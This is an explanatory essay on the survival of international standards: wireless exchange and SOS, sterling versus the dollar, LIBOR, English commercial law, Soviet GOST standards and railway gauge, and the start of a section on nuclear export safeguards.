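The Italian delegate Luigi Solari replied that receivers responded differently to the same signal, so traffic between systems would always be unreliable. He proposed adopting the best single system for the time being. He claimed no fixed preference, but the only system he praised was Marconi's, which the Italian government had a contract to use. The British delegate, J. C. Lamb, said that his government had no legal power over messages to ships outside territorial waters, and that companies that had paid for stations might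 reasonably object to serving every competitor. He suggested a higher charge for messages from ships with rival equipment, and accepted that any station should answer a ship in distress where it could.

The French delegate Bordelongue argued that the best time to make rules was before anyone had much to lose, because delay would increase the harm to private interests. Britain's position already illustrated his point. Seven delegations agreed on a draft that obliged coast stations to serve all ships, while Britain and Italy recorded reservations instead of signing. The following year Parliament gave the Postmaster-General control of wireless stations in the United Kingdom, which removed much of Lamb's legal objection.

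#### Berlin, 1906

A larger conference met in Berlin in October 1906. Tower (1906), in *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*, reports that the Americans had come to insist on exchange between all stations. They said the US Navy had used eight different systems for three years and that these could communicate with one another.

The conference kept the rule for messages between ship and shore unchanged, as Article 3 of the convention. A protocol accommodated Britain's contracts with Marconi by letting a government exempt some coast stations if it opened others nearby to serve everyone.

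A proposal to require ships to exchange messages with each other caused a worse dispute. The American delegation had thought such a rule premature in 1903, but now it demanded one, and at first no other country supported it. A British delegate promised to fight it "tooth and nail". Britain then offered to accept the rule for messages about saving life and property, but the Americans refused to compromise and won by an almost unanimous vote. Since Britain might have walked out, the conference moved the clause to a supplementary agreement that each state could choose whether to sign.

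According to the signature lists, 27 states signed the convention and 21 signed the supplementary agreement. Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal declined to sign the latter. Italy also said it could not ratify the convention itself until its Marconi contract expired, unless the company agreed to an earlier date.

The convention took effect in July 1908, and its members had to impose it on the private companies they licensed. They could also set their own terms for messages from stations outside the agreement, which made staying out risky. In 1909 the British Post Office took over Marconi's coast stations in Britain. A 1912 conference in London made exchange between ships compulsory for all members. The United States, which had fought hardest for the rule, did not ratify the 1906 convention until that year.

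#### Why the company lost

The Marconi Company was still the largest in its field in 1912, so a fall in its market share does not explain the defeat of its rule against communicating with rival sets. The rule was weak because only the company gained from it. Other countries used the Greenwich meridian because it helped their own sailors, whereas even a shipowner with a Marconi set would have been better off if it could reach every ship. The company also needed land for its coast stations, and governments could let it operate them only if they served everyone.

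A rule that many states adopt does not always prevail over a company's rule. Germany, France and the United States all had manufacturers that stood to gain from open exchange, and Krasner would expect countries of that size to get their way. A group of small states with no radio industry might have had to accept Marconi's terms. Compromise also helped keep Britain in the system, since it could sign the convention without the clause on ships. It accepted that clause six years later.

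### SOS

The 1906 conference also had to settle on a distress call. In 1904 the Marconi Company had told its operators to send CQD. Telegraph clerks already used CQ to call all stations, and the company added D for distress. Germany's 1905 regulations prescribed three dots, three dashes and three dots, sent without a pause. People write this as SOS, but the letters do not stand for anything.

The German signal, SOS, was harder to mistake than CQD. An operator who missed the last letter of CQD heard only an ordinary call to all stations, while nothing else sounded like SOS. ITU's *International Radiotelegraph Conference (Berlin, 1906)* records that the conference chose SOS and gave it priority over other messages. Marconi operators kept using CQD out of habit for some years. In April 1912 the Titanic's operators sent CQD first, then both calls.

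A distress call is a pure coordination standard, because a ship in danger wants the signal that the most listeners will recognise, so there was no reason to keep two signals for long. Britain gave up nothing by using the German one, and kept using it during two wars against Germany.

The German Empire collapsed in 1918, and the peace treaty took away most of Germany's undersea cables. By then SOS was the shared distress signal of the convention's members, and the Washington radio conference of 1927 kept it.

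The IMO replaced both Morse code and SOS in maritime distress service with a system in which a ship in trouble sends an automatic digital alert by radio or satellite, giving its identity and usually its position. Ships introduced the system between 1992 and 1 February 1999, and shipowners no longer had to employ a specialist who could read Morse. Amateur radio operators still use the code that the Paris conference adopted in 1865.

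## Money and contracts: sterling, LIBOR and English law

A century ago, a merchant shipping goods from Germany to South America might finance the voyage with a bill payable in London, in pounds. A common currency saves traders trouble, as common lights do for ships' crews, but people also hold currencies, and they lose money when one falls in value. Parties with no other link to Britain came to use the pound, a London interest rate called LIBOR, and English contract law. The pound has since lost its lead to the dollar and regulators have shut LIBOR down, but English law is still the leading choice in shipping disputes.

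### When the dollar overtook sterling

Central banks hold foreign currency as *reserves*, which back their own money. Traders borrow foreign currency to pay for goods in transit, and governments issue bonds in it because foreigners rarely want to lend in the borrower's own currency. A currency can lead in one of these uses but not in another.

The older account of sterling's decline is usually credited to the economist Robert Triffin, writing in 1960. The American economy outgrew Britain's in the 1870s, American trade overtook British trade by 1913, and the United States was the largest lender by the end of the First World War. Yet in this account sterling remained the leading currency until shortly after 1945, 30 to 70 years after Britain lost its primacy, depending on the measure. Triffin put sterling's share of the world's currency reserves at about 80 per cent in 1928 and 70 per cent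 in 1938, but did not explain how he got the figures. His account also fit economists' models of network effects.

Central banks published how much foreign currency they held, but not which currencies, so it was hard to tell how much was in dollars and how much in pounds. Eichengreen and Flandreau (2009), in *The rise and fall of the dollar*, collected the missing figures from the banks' archives. Their 1929 figures cover 16 countries, which held about three quarters of the world's currency reserves. Dollars and pounds together made up 97 per cent of the total, and the dollar was ahead. In the four countries with unbroken records for the 1920s (Italy, Norway, Spain and Switzerland), the dollar passed sterling in about 1924. In a group of nine countries, it did so at some point between 1924 and 1926.

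The Bank of France bought so much foreign currency in 1926 and 1927 that it ended up with about half the world's foreign currency reserves. At first it held slightly more pounds than dollars, which briefly put sterling back ahead of the dollar in global reserves.

Sterling's longer recovery came in the 1930s, after a crisis that hurt both the pound and the dollar. Britain stopped converting pounds into gold in September 1931, and the pound fell. The Bank of France lost so much on its sterling that the French government had to rescue it. Central banks sold dollars as well as pounds, and foreign currency fell from 36 per cent of their reserves in 1930 to 8 per cent in 1932. After the United States devalued the dollar in 1933, central banks again held more sterling than dollars until war approached. Eichengreen and Flandreau attribute this mainly to the politics of the sterling area, a group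 of countries that tied their currencies to the pound. Scandinavian central banks, for example, held no dollars for a time. But central banks in Central Europe, outside the area, also chose pounds when they rebuilt their reserves.

Trade finance also moved to the dollar early. In 1914 hardly anyone used dollar acceptances, which are bank promises to pay for goods at a later date. *The Federal Reserve, the Bank of England* (Flandreau and Eichengreen, 2012) dates the shift to the First World War and the years just after it. The Federal Reserve, the new American central bank, helped by standing ready to trade acceptances, so holders could easily sell them.

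### The evidence from government bonds

Chitu, Eichengreen and Mehl (2012), in *When did the dollar overtake sterling as the leading international currency?*, looked at what governments owed abroad. They used United Nations figures on the foreign public debt of 33 countries from 1914 to 1946, broken down by currency. Britain and the United States are not in the sample, so every debt in pounds or dollars was in a foreign currency. In 1929 the 33 governments owed about $10 billion in pounds and $7 billion in dollars, and very little in anything else. When the dollar overtook sterling depends on how one counts:

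| Method of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| All 33 countries | Sterling 51%, dollar 45% in 1931 |
| All 33, with exchange rates held constant | Dollar about 40%, never close to sterling in 1931 |
| Without five Commonwealth countries | Dollar ahead in 1929 |
| Every country given equal weight | Dollar ahead by the mid-1920s |
| Without the Commonwealth or countries that borrowed in only one of the two currencies | Dollar ahead from the late 1920s and never overtaken |

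Chitu and colleagues' main date for the dollar overtaking sterling is 1929. They leave out Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand and South Africa because political ties pushed those countries towards London. Excluding them is reasonable for finding out which currency borrowers preferred when they were free to choose. It is less suitable for judging whether a standard outlasts the power that set it, because political ties are one of the ways a declining power keeps its standards in use. With the five included, sterling was still slightly ahead in 1931, and the dollar took a permanent lead only in the early 1940s.

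France is a bigger problem for the 1929 date. It owed almost 60 per cent of all the dollar debt in the sample, and 80 to 90 per cent of its foreign debt was wartime borrowing from allied governments. Such loans are weak evidence of what borrowers preferred in the open market. When Chitu and colleagues left France out, both currencies still had large shares, which is a more modest result than a dollar lead. The count that weights countries equally is more helpful, since France is then only one of 33, and it gives an even earlier date.

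Sterling also drew level with the dollar again in the bond market after 1933, because about two thirds of outstanding dollar bonds had defaulted, roughly double the proportion for sterling bonds. American banks had lent to riskier borrowers, while the Commonwealth kept paying its debts. In 1934 Congress barred governments in default from raising new loans in the United States.

#### Why the dollar won

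Chitu and colleagues then estimated what changed a currency's share of each country's debt from year to year. Their model included the previous year's share, the issuing country's share of world output, its inflation, and its *financial depth*, measured by bank assets as a percentage of national income.

The study found that financial depth was the main cause of the dollar's rise. A ten-point increase in the ratio of bank assets to national income added about three points to a currency's share within a year. American bank assets grew from 70 to 100 per cent of national income between 1918 and 1932, enough on its own to raise the dollar's share by almost 50 points. The American share of world output fell from 30 to 22 per cent over the same years, which worked against the dollar. Britain's share of world output fell from 13 to 8 per cent, which was the largest cause of sterling's decline that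 the study could identify.

I would trust the direction of the finding more than the figure of 50 points. In 1931 and 1932 the American ratio kept rising only because national income was falling faster than bank assets, which few people would call financial development. With exchange rates held constant, the effect is smaller and not statistically significant by the usual test. The causation might also run backwards, if foreign governments that borrowed in New York left the money in New York banks, but Chitu and colleagues tested for this with other measures of financial depth and found no sign of it. The Federal Reserve's part in trade finance also supports the direction of the finding.

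The study also found strong inertia. Only about 2 per cent of any adjustment happened in a single year, so getting halfway took about 29 years. This is compatible with its argument that an incumbent's advantages are overrated, because small yearly gains add up when the pressure is constant. At those rates, a lasting ten-point rise in the ratio increases the currency's share by three points in the first year and by about 27 over ten years.

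#### The objections

Ghosh, Ostry and Tsangarides, whose objection Chitu and colleagues discuss, pointed out that gold made up about two thirds of the world's reserves between the wars, so central banks could leave the pound without agreeing on another currency. They can't do that as easily now. This is a good objection to drawing lessons from reserves, but it is weaker for bonds, because governments borrowed in currencies and bonds tied to gold were only about 3 per cent of the total.

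The economist Kristin Forbes objected that finance now matters more than trade in deciding which currency people use, so the history of trade credit is a poor guide. The bond study was partly a response to her, since bonds are finance. But the evidence still comes from a single change of leading currency, from sterling to the dollar, which took place between two English-speaking allies and was interrupted by a depression.

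Even on the newer evidence, the dollar took the lead in reserves about half a century after the American economy became larger than Britain's, but only about a decade after American trade overtook Britain's, and less than that after the United States became the largest lender. Lending is closest to what an international currency is for. By that measure, sterling outlasted Britain's lead in finance by a few years in reserves and trade credit, and by perhaps twenty in government bonds if the Commonwealth is included.

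### LIBOR

Much of the dollar's business later returned to London. By the 1960s, banks there were taking deposits and lending in dollars, beyond the reach of American caps on deposit interest. In *LIBOR*, Hou and Skeie (2014) trace the London Interbank Offered Rate to an $80 million loan to the Shah of Iran in 1969, arranged by the Greek banker Minos Zombanakis. The loan's interest rate varied with the funding costs reported by a group of banks.

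This arrangement protected lenders, because a bank that borrows at LIBOR and lends at LIBOR plus two percentage points earns two points whether interest rates rise or fall. Loans and derivatives of this kind multiplied in the early 1980s, and in 1986 the British Bankers' Association, a trade body, took over the rate and published it for the dollar, the pound and the yen. It did so partly because the reporting banks now owed a lot of money at LIBOR, which gave them an incentive to report low figures.

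American traders at first used the interest rate on US Treasury bills as their benchmark. But a bank's borrowing costs can rise when the government's do not, so a bank that hedged with Treasury bills could still lose money. From the late 1980s to the early 1990s, traders moved to rates based on what banks paid to borrow dollars in London. *LIBOR and "benchmark tipping"* (2019), a note from the Bank for International Settlements, describes this as a market-driven process that depended on network effects. By 2013 LIBOR set the payments on more than $300 trillion of contracts, and on many American mortgages and student loans.

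LIBOR began after Britain had lost its economic primacy, and it spread because London had the banks and the dollar deposits, so it owed little to Victorian power.

#### How banks manipulated it

Each working day the association asked a panel of banks what rate they would pay to borrow from other banks just before 11 a.m. For most currencies 16 banks answered. The calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest answers and averaged the other eight. The banks did not have to show that they had borrowed, or could have borrowed, at the rate they gave.

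Dropping the highest and lowest answers limited what one bank could do, but the sums at stake were so large that even a tiny change was valuable. If a bank among the middle eight lowers its answer by 0.08 percentage points and stays in the middle eight, the average falls by 0.01 points. On $10 billion of contracts, that is worth $250,000 over three months.

Banks had two motives for making false LIBOR submissions. During the financial crisis that began in 2007, a bank that admitted to high borrowing costs looked weak, and one instruction at Barclays was to "keep LIBOR submissions lower to protect Barclays' reputation". Traders also asked colleagues for submissions that would benefit their trading positions. Barclays, UBS, RBS and Rabobank together paid more than $3.5 billion to settle with regulators.

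The criminal cases went less well. ABC News' *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026) reports that British prosecutors won nine convictions for rigging LIBOR and its euro equivalent, Euribor, and lost 11 cases. Courts have since overturned seven of the nine. The UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025) held that a bank could usually borrow at a range of rates, and that the rate it submitted was a matter of opinion. The trial judge had told the jury that any submission influenced by trading advantage was automatically dishonest, when the jury should have decided that for itself. The Supreme Court added that there was ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Tom Hayes, the best-known defendant. In October 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of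 five more traders on the same reasoning.

LIBOR was a coordination standard for its users, but following its rules cost the banks that supplied it money, because they could gain every day by skewing the rates they submitted.

#### How regulators ended it

LIBOR had a deeper problem than the scandal, because banks had largely stopped making the loans it was supposed to measure. Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, gave an extreme case. For one combination of currency and loan period, about a dozen banks submitted a rate every business day of 2016, although together they made only 15 potentially qualifying transactions that year. The scandal alone does not explain LIBOR's end, since traders also went on trial over Euribor, and lenders in the euro area still use a reformed version of it.

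Bailey (2017), in *The future of LIBOR*, also reported that users' most common reasons for staying with LIBOR were that others already used it and that contracts on other rates were harder to trade. He thought users would never leave without a deadline. Swiss banks had long known that a Swiss benchmark would disappear, but did no serious work on replacing it until they had a date. Bailey therefore asked the LIBOR banks to continue voluntarily until the end of 2021, after which he would neither persuade nor compel them to do so.

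| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2013 | The Financial Conduct Authority starts regulating LIBOR |
| July 2017 | Bailey announces that official support will end after 2021 |
| End of 2021 | Banks stop submitting rates for sterling, the euro, the Swiss franc and the yen, and for two of the dollar loan periods |
| End of June 2023 | Banks stop submitting the remaining dollar rates |
| 28 March 2024 | The last sterling rate appears |
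| 30 September 2024 | The last three dollar rates appear |

The dates come from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). After the banks stopped submitting rates, the administrator calculated "synthetic" rates by formula. These gave people with old contracts more time to change them, and regulators barred their use in new contracts. Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of many derivatives trades, converted their contracts in bulk. FX News Group's *FCA confirms end of US dollar LIBOR bank panel* reports that most other derivatives switched under a common industry text.

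New contracts mostly use a separate rate for each currency, based on actual overnight lending. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes the dollar rate, so the United States now supplies the benchmark for its own currency. British regulators led the closure of LIBOR and worked with their American, Swiss and Japanese counterparts to set dates for the change, so the United States did not have to overcome British opposition.

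### English law in other people's contracts

Closing LIBOR also meant amending old dollar bonds governed by English law. An American statute replaced LIBOR in old contracts, but it did not by itself settle the matter for bonds under foreign law. *Synthetic US dollar LIBOR*, an assessment by the bond-market trade association ICMA, therefore treats these bonds as a separate task.

Most countries let the parties to an international contract choose which law governs it and where they will settle disputes. A Greek shipowner and a Chinese charterer who distrust each other's courts may choose England because neither is based there. English judges have also decided commercial cases for centuries, especially on shipping and insurance, so a lawyer can often predict how they will read a clause. Many standard shipping contracts specify English law and London arbitration, and the parties keep those terms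 unless somebody objects.

In arbitration, the parties appoint private judges, whose decisions courts in about 170 countries will enforce under a 1958 treaty. English courts rarely interfere with these decisions. According to *London Retains Status as Global Arbitration Hub*, an article by the law firm Akin Gump, English law governed 78 per cent of cases at the London Court of International Arbitration, which is unsurprising. More significantly, it was also the most common choice at the International Chamber of Commerce in Paris, where it governed 15 per cent of cases. It ranked second at the main arbitration centres in Singapore, Hong Kong and Stockholm.

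Britain registers under 1 per cent of the world's merchant ships by tonnage, but London still handles most of the maritime arbitrations counted at the three leading centres. HFW's *Maritime Arbitration in Numbers* (2026) gives these figures for new cases in 2025:

| Centre | New maritime arbitrations | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| London | 2,015 | Cases reported by members of the London Maritime Arbitrators Association |
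| Singapore | 168 | 85 and 83 at its two main arbitration bodies |
| Hong Kong | About 77 | HFW's estimate from the share of cases classed as maritime at the main centre |

Hong Kong's specialist maritime group also reported 144 arbitrator appointments, which cannot be added to the 77 because one case can involve several appointments. London's association relies on its members to report their cases and cannot confirm that every case took place in London.

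HFW, a law firm, sells its services in this market, including in London, Singapore and Hong Kong, so it has a commercial interest in showing that arbitration is thriving. It has less interest in favouring any one of the three cities. Its figures come mostly from the arbitration bodies, and London's lead is too large for the counting problems to explain.

The trend is harder to interpret. London's total rose 16 per cent in 2025 to its highest in more than a decade, but the association has noticed that cases tend to increase when wars and other shocks disrupt shipping. Comparing London with Singapore avoids some of this problem, since the same shocks affect both. Singapore's caseload was about 5 per cent of London's in 2022, 9 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. At that pace, it would take decades to catch up.

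### Why the law kept its lead and the currency did not

A currency depends on the strength of the country that issues it. Foreigners who held pounds in 1931 lost money because Britain could not keep its promise to pay in gold. They also needed plenty of safe sterling assets to buy and a deep market to sell them in, and Britain found these harder to supply as its share of the world economy shrank. English law depends less on that strength. A 1900 English judgment on a charter contract is just as useful to a Greek shipowner now that the British economy is relatively smaller, and Britain needs only a few good courts and enough experienced arbitrators to keep resolving such disputes.

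The difference between sterling and English law lies more in how quickly a rival can offer something as good than in how hard it is to switch. A government could issue its next bond in dollars and leave its old sterling bonds alone, and a shipowner can just as easily write Singapore law into the next contract. But while the Federal Reserve helped build a market in dollar trade credit within about ten years, nobody can build up a century of decided cases that fast, and every new English ruling makes the existing body of cases a little more useful. Contracts are also linked. If the charter, the cargo documents and the insurance are all under English law, changing one risks a mismatch with the others.

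The survival of British standards also depended on what the United States wanted. American officials wanted the dollar used abroad, and in the 1920s the State Department supported the New York banks that sought foreign borrowers. The United States also had its own commercial law, and New York law now governs much of the world's dollar lending. English law therefore shares its role in finance with New York law. Its clearest lead is in shipping, where American firms never became dominant for long.

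Sterling lasted longest in countries where Britain had political influence. Parties choose English law voluntarily, so its use depends on Britain's reputation for fair courts rather than on that influence. Britain could lose this reputation much faster than its share of world trade. The Arbitration Act 2025 made modest changes, such as letting arbitrators dismiss hopeless claims early. Singapore and Hong Kong are already reviewing their own arbitration laws.

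Hong Kong also has an advantage that London cannot copy, because a party to an eligible arbitration there can ask mainland Chinese courts to freeze the other side's assets before the case is decided. This could draw more disputes with Chinese companies away from London. Even so, Hong Kong's maritime arbitrators work under terms closely modelled on London's, so much of the English standard would move with the disputes.

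## Soviet product standards and railway gauge after 1991

Britain declined over decades, and foreign shipowners had no political reason to drop English law. The Soviet Union broke up within months in 1991, and several of its neighbours then wanted as little as possible to do with Moscow. Its fifteen successor states all began with the same product standards and almost the same railway track. Most kept both, at least at first, but a few have since spent heavily to get rid of them.

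### The GOST system

*GOST* is short for the Russian words for "state standard". A GOST might specify the thread of a bolt, the layout of an engineering drawing or the contents of a tin of stewed beef. The standards had the force of law. Many were coordination standards, needed because factories in one republic bought parts from factories in another. Others were costly to follow. A cannery, for example, could save money by putting less beef in the tin.

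In February 1992 the heads of eight republics' standards bodies met in Minsk and urged their governments to keep a common system. Three more bodies joined the appeal, and the governments signed an agreement in Moscow on 13 March. This account comes from the council that the agreement created, whose report appears in the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Review of Developments in Standardization Activities* (2002). The Baltic states and Georgia stayed out of the agreement.

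The agreement made the Soviet standards the joint property of eleven states. The heads of the national standards bodies take turns leading the council, which has its office in Minsk. In June 1992 they agreed to recognise one another's product certificates. Political upheaval had often led new governments to adopt the metre, but after the Soviet collapse the new governments had a reason to keep their existing standards, because their factories still depended on each other.

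By 2002 the shared stock held more than 19,300 documents. The members had written more than 3,800 of them since 1992, so roughly four fifths must have been Soviet. Because the council could also adopt international and European standards as GOSTs, a recent GOST may be little more than a translation of an ISO standard.

### Who kept GOST and who cancelled it

Belarus and Kazakhstan still work within this system. Both belong, with Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, to the Russian-led Eurasian Economic Union, which has common product-safety rules. The members' standards institutes signed an agreement in December 2020 to develop standards together, according to gostinfo.ru, the website of Russia's standards information centre. According to the same site, the wider council accepted 339 shared documents at one meeting around the end of 2019. The council had averaged fewer than 400 new documents a year in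 its first decade, so the system was still busy nearly thirty years after the Soviet Union ended.

The Baltic states left the GOST system by joining Europe's. They applied for EU membership in 1995 and joined in 2004. Members of the European standards committee, CEN, must adopt every European standard as a national one and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it, so membership left the three governments little to decide about GOST.

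Ukraine signed the 1992 agreement and kept GOST for more than twenty years. In December 2014 its prime minister, Arseniy Yatsenyuk, announced that the country was rejecting Soviet and Russian standards and would introduce 15,000 new ones under its association agreement with the EU. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine to switch to European model of standardization* quotes him setting a target of 2016, which he called "an optimistic deadline".

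Ukraine took until 2019 to repeal most of its Soviet standards. According to the Ministry of Economy's *Since January 1, 2019 more than 90% of Soviet GOSTs became null* (2019), the national standards body had 12,090 to repeal. It ordered the repeals in 2015, set them to take effect between 2016 and 1 January 2019, and asked businesses which standards they still needed. After those consultations, 1,173 stayed in force until January 2022, and the ministry expected requests to keep some for longer.

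The Soviet standards that survived included those that other regulations cited and those for which nobody had yet written a replacement. The rules for engineering drawings also stayed, because the country's engineers had learned to draw that way and workshops had to be able to read the drawings.

Ukraine also separated safety requirements from design rules, which GOST had combined. Compulsory technical regulations now set the safety requirements, and according to UNIAN's *Ukraine scraps Soviet GOST standards*, they do not prescribe a product's design as the old standards did. National standards stopped being compulsory in September 2017, according to the International Trade Administration's *Ukraine Country Commercial Guide*, a US government handbook for exporters.

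By 2019 Ukraine had adopted 5,105 new national standards, 91 per cent of them in line with the EU's, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s Cabinet plans to adopt 3,000 European standards this year* (2019). Interfax's *Ukraine adopts whole package of European standards* reports that it has since adopted the full set. The government hopes this will lead sooner to an agreement that makes it easier for Ukrainian goods to enter the EU.

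### Why the track stayed 1,520 mm wide

The Russian Empire chose a track five feet (1,524 mm) wide for the railway it built between St Petersburg and Moscow in the 1840s, and Soviet engineers later narrowed the standard to 1,520 mm. Most of Europe uses 1,435 mm. Where the two meet, railway workers have to move the cargo to other wagons or lift each wagon and change its wheels. Some trains have adjustable axles, but these are expensive.

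A factory can certify its goods to GOST for one customer and to a European standard for another. Railway track is less flexible. A railway can serve two gauges by adding a third rail if the gauges differ enough, but the Russian and European gauges differ by only 85 mm, which is less than the width of a rail's base. A line that carries both kinds of train therefore needs four rails.

Railways can change gauge quickly in the right conditions. Over two days in 1886, railways in the American South moved one rail inwards on about 11,500 miles of track, most of it also five-foot gauge. Armies changed the gauge in the Baltic region several times during the two world wars. In both cases, though, workers were moving rails spiked to wooden sleepers. Concrete sleepers hold the rails at a fixed distance, so a railway today would have to replace the sleepers as well as adapt or scrap its wagons and locomotives.

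Changing gauge would have been costly, and the first country to convert would also have cut itself off from its neighbours' freight. For years the Baltic ports earned much of their income from Russian oil, coal and fertiliser, which reached them on 1,520 mm track. All fifteen former Soviet states still run most of their trains on that gauge.

### New track at 1,435 mm

The EU revised the rules for its main transport network in 2024. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, any new railway line on the most important parts of that network must be able to carry 1,435 mm trains. The deadline is the end of 2030 for the core network and 2040 for an extended one. A line counts as new if construction had not started when the regulation took effect in July 2024. Countries with no planned new line to another member's border may use a cost-benefit analysis to justify building to another gauge.

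The regulation's requirements for existing track are much looser. Countries with a different gauge had two years to assess whether converting their lines on the main European corridors would be worthwhile, and then have a year to draw up a migration plan "where relevant". A country that finds the cost too high does not have to convert anything. On 24 November 2026, Latvia's transport ministry presented a study on moving the Latvian and Estonian railways to the European gauge (Satiksmes ministrija, *Iepazīstina ar pētījuma rezultātiem par Latvijas un Igaunijas dzelzceļa sistēmu pāreju*).

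Rail Baltica, the largest of the new lines, will run about 870 kilometres from Tallinn through Riga and Kaunas to the Polish border, with a branch to Vilnius. The governments are building it beside the old network instead of converting it. A 2017 study put the cost at €5.8 billion. *Derailing Putin's Influence in the Baltics* (Hague Institute of Geopolitics, 2026) puts it at more than €23 billion.

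The EU's deadline for the first phase of Rail Baltica is the end of 2030. On 22 September 2026 Latvia's prime minister said this was unrealistic and that the three countries had agreed on 2034. Lithuania's transport minister said his country was still working towards 2030 (15min, *Ministras*). The countries' joint declaration gives no completion year but commits them to finishing within the EU budget that runs to 2034 (Jensen 2026, *Rail Baltica main line delayed to 2034*). It asks for at least €10 billion from that budget and for the EU to pay up to 85 per cent of the cost.

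| Line | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rail Baltica in Estonia | More than 100 km under construction |
| Rail Baltica in Latvia | Preparatory work on 30 km |
| Rail Baltica in Lithuania | 114 km under construction |
| Uzhhorod, Ukraine, to the EU border (22 km) | Open since September 2025 |
| Polish border to Lviv (about 80 km) | Construction due to start in 2027 |
| Chernivtsi, Ukraine, to Suceava, Romania | Planned |

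The Ukrainian entries come from The Village Україна's *Будівництво євроколії від польського кордону до Львова перенесли на 2027 рік* (2026). In 2025 a minister had said that the Lviv line would be finished by 2027. Its estimated cost is €219 million, or under €3 million a kilometre, compared with more than €25 million a kilometre for Rail Baltica, a new railway built for speeds of up to 249 km/h. Ukraine hopes to cover the cost in roughly equal parts from an EU grant, a European Investment Bank loan and its own budget, but only the grant is secure.

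Ukraine has about 20,000 kilometres of railway, so the Uzhhorod line is about 0.1 per cent of the network. The national railway company does not plan to abandon the old gauge. It told The Village Україна that 1,435 mm track would open international routes, while 1,520 mm track would still carry domestic freight and link the rest of the country.

### Trade or security

Trade or fear of Russia might explain which countries left the Soviet standards. Their governments might have wanted to sell to the EU or to loosen ties that Russia could exploit.

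Trade explains countries' choices of product standards well. The Baltic states turned to western markets in the 1990s and adopted European standards as part of joining the EU. Belarus trades mostly with Russia and kept GOST. Kazakhstan is harder to explain because it sells much of its oil in Europe, but oil buyers do not ask for GOST certificates. It also buys a large share of its manufactured goods from Russia, and a common standard is useful for those. But fear of Russia would lead to the same choices, since Belarus is Russia's military ally and Kazakhstan has a very long border with it.

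The two explanations are slightly easier to separate in Ukraine. It joined the World Trade Organization in 2008, which requires members to base their rules on international standards, and finished negotiating its EU agreement in 2011, but it kept more than 12,000 Soviet standards. The announcement that it would drop them came nine months after Russia annexed Crimea. Trade had been a reason to move towards European standards for years, but the war seems to have made the change urgent.

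The two causes are also hard to separate, because the war redirected trade. Russia bought about a quarter of Ukraine's exports in 2013 and less than a tenth in 2019. Some later steps had nothing to do with customers. Ukrinform's *Ukraine terminates agreement with CIS on arms standards* reports that Ukraine left a post-Soviet agreement on arms standards, citing the aim of joining NATO that is now in its constitution.

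Trade is a poor explanation for changes of railway gauge. The Baltic states had been selling mainly to the west for two decades before they began the main construction work on the European-gauge Rail Baltica line. Finland inherited the Russian gauge and kept it after leaving the empire in 1917 and joining the EU in 1995. It announced plans to move to the European gauge only in 2025, two years after joining NATO. The EU's own rule on gauge fits this pattern. The European Commission left gauge out of its December 2021 draft and added it in July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Trade was also among its reasons, since Ukrainian grain was piling up at the border.

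Planning for Rail Baltica began earlier than this, and a 2011 study had already recommended a new 1,435 mm line, so security does not explain why the project began. It probably helps explain why three small countries have persisted with it at four times the original price. Even this explanation calls for caution, because the September declaration uses security and military mobility to justify its request for money, and in 2026 those are the arguments most likely to secure EU funding.

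Politicians have openly linked these standards to the power that set them. Ukraine's ministry urged companies to stop using GOSTs partly because they were acts of an "already non-existing state". In November 2026 the mayor of Lviv, Andriy Sadovyi, asked the government to pay for the new line and called it a question of security. He said Ukraine could be connected to Russia by broad track or to the European Union by narrow track. The finance minister replied that the project was important but he needed to know its full cost and who would cover it, according to the Ukrainian channel 24 Канал.

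Hostility was enough to remove about 11,000 standards documents within four years, but so far it has led to only 22 kilometres of new track in Ukraine. Governments that have gone further, such as those of the Baltic states, have relied on the EU to pay most of the cost. A successor power that wants others to adopt its standard can therefore lower their cost of switching, although even €10 billion would cover less than half the cost of Rail Baltica.

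The metre also reached Ukraine through a Soviet reform, but Ukraine became a full member of the Metre Convention in 2018, while it was cancelling its GOSTs. International bodies oversaw both the metre and the GOSTs, but Russia was by far the largest member of the GOST body in Minsk, and after 2014 Ukraine had little reason to regard that body's standards as neutral.

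## American conditions on nuclear exports

In the 1960s the United States dominated the export of nuclear reactors and required buyers to accept checks that they were not using the reactors to make bombs. As with the load line, a seller who insists on this rule can lose orders to one who does not. Russia is now the largest exporter. The other large suppliers adopted the main American condition while the American lead was collapsing. A stricter condition from 2009 has hardly spread, and the United States has made exceptions to both.

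### Inspections, enrichment and reprocessing

*Safeguards* are the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna confirms that a country is not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Inspectors audit records, measure uranium and plutonium, and fit seals and cameras. How much they may see depends on what the country has accepted:

| Arrangement | What the inspectors cover |
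|---|---|
| Safeguards on supplied items | Only what the seller delivered, and any material made with it |
| Full-scope safeguards | All nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities |
| Additional Protocol | Also undeclared sites, uranium mines and research sites that hold no nuclear material |

Under the narrowest safeguards, a country can run an inspected power station and also an uninspected plant that makes material for bombs. A seller who demands full-scope safeguards is asking the buyer to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection, including those the seller had no part in building.

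*Enrichment* raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium atom that splits most easily. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and the rest are heavier. A plant has to remove about 825 of the heavier atoms to reach 4 per cent, a typical level for power-station fuel, about 965 to reach 20 per cent, and about 992 to reach the 90 per cent that weapons designers want. Uranium at 20 per cent is therefore already close to bomb material, although real plants lose some uranium-235 and the effort is not proportional to the number of atoms removed. The same plant can make both fuel and bomb material, so the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Mirage* argues that it matters who controls the plant, as well as who monitors it.

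A reactor turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium. *Reprocessing* dissolves the used fuel and separates out the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or a bomb.

### How a strict seller loses an order

If a government would pay $300 million to keep inspectors out of its other nuclear facilities, a seller who demands full-scope safeguards has to offer a deal $300 million better, in price or quality, than a less demanding rival's. In 1979 Argentina chose a West German reactor over a cheaper Canadian one, largely because Canada insisted on inspections of all Argentina's nuclear facilities.

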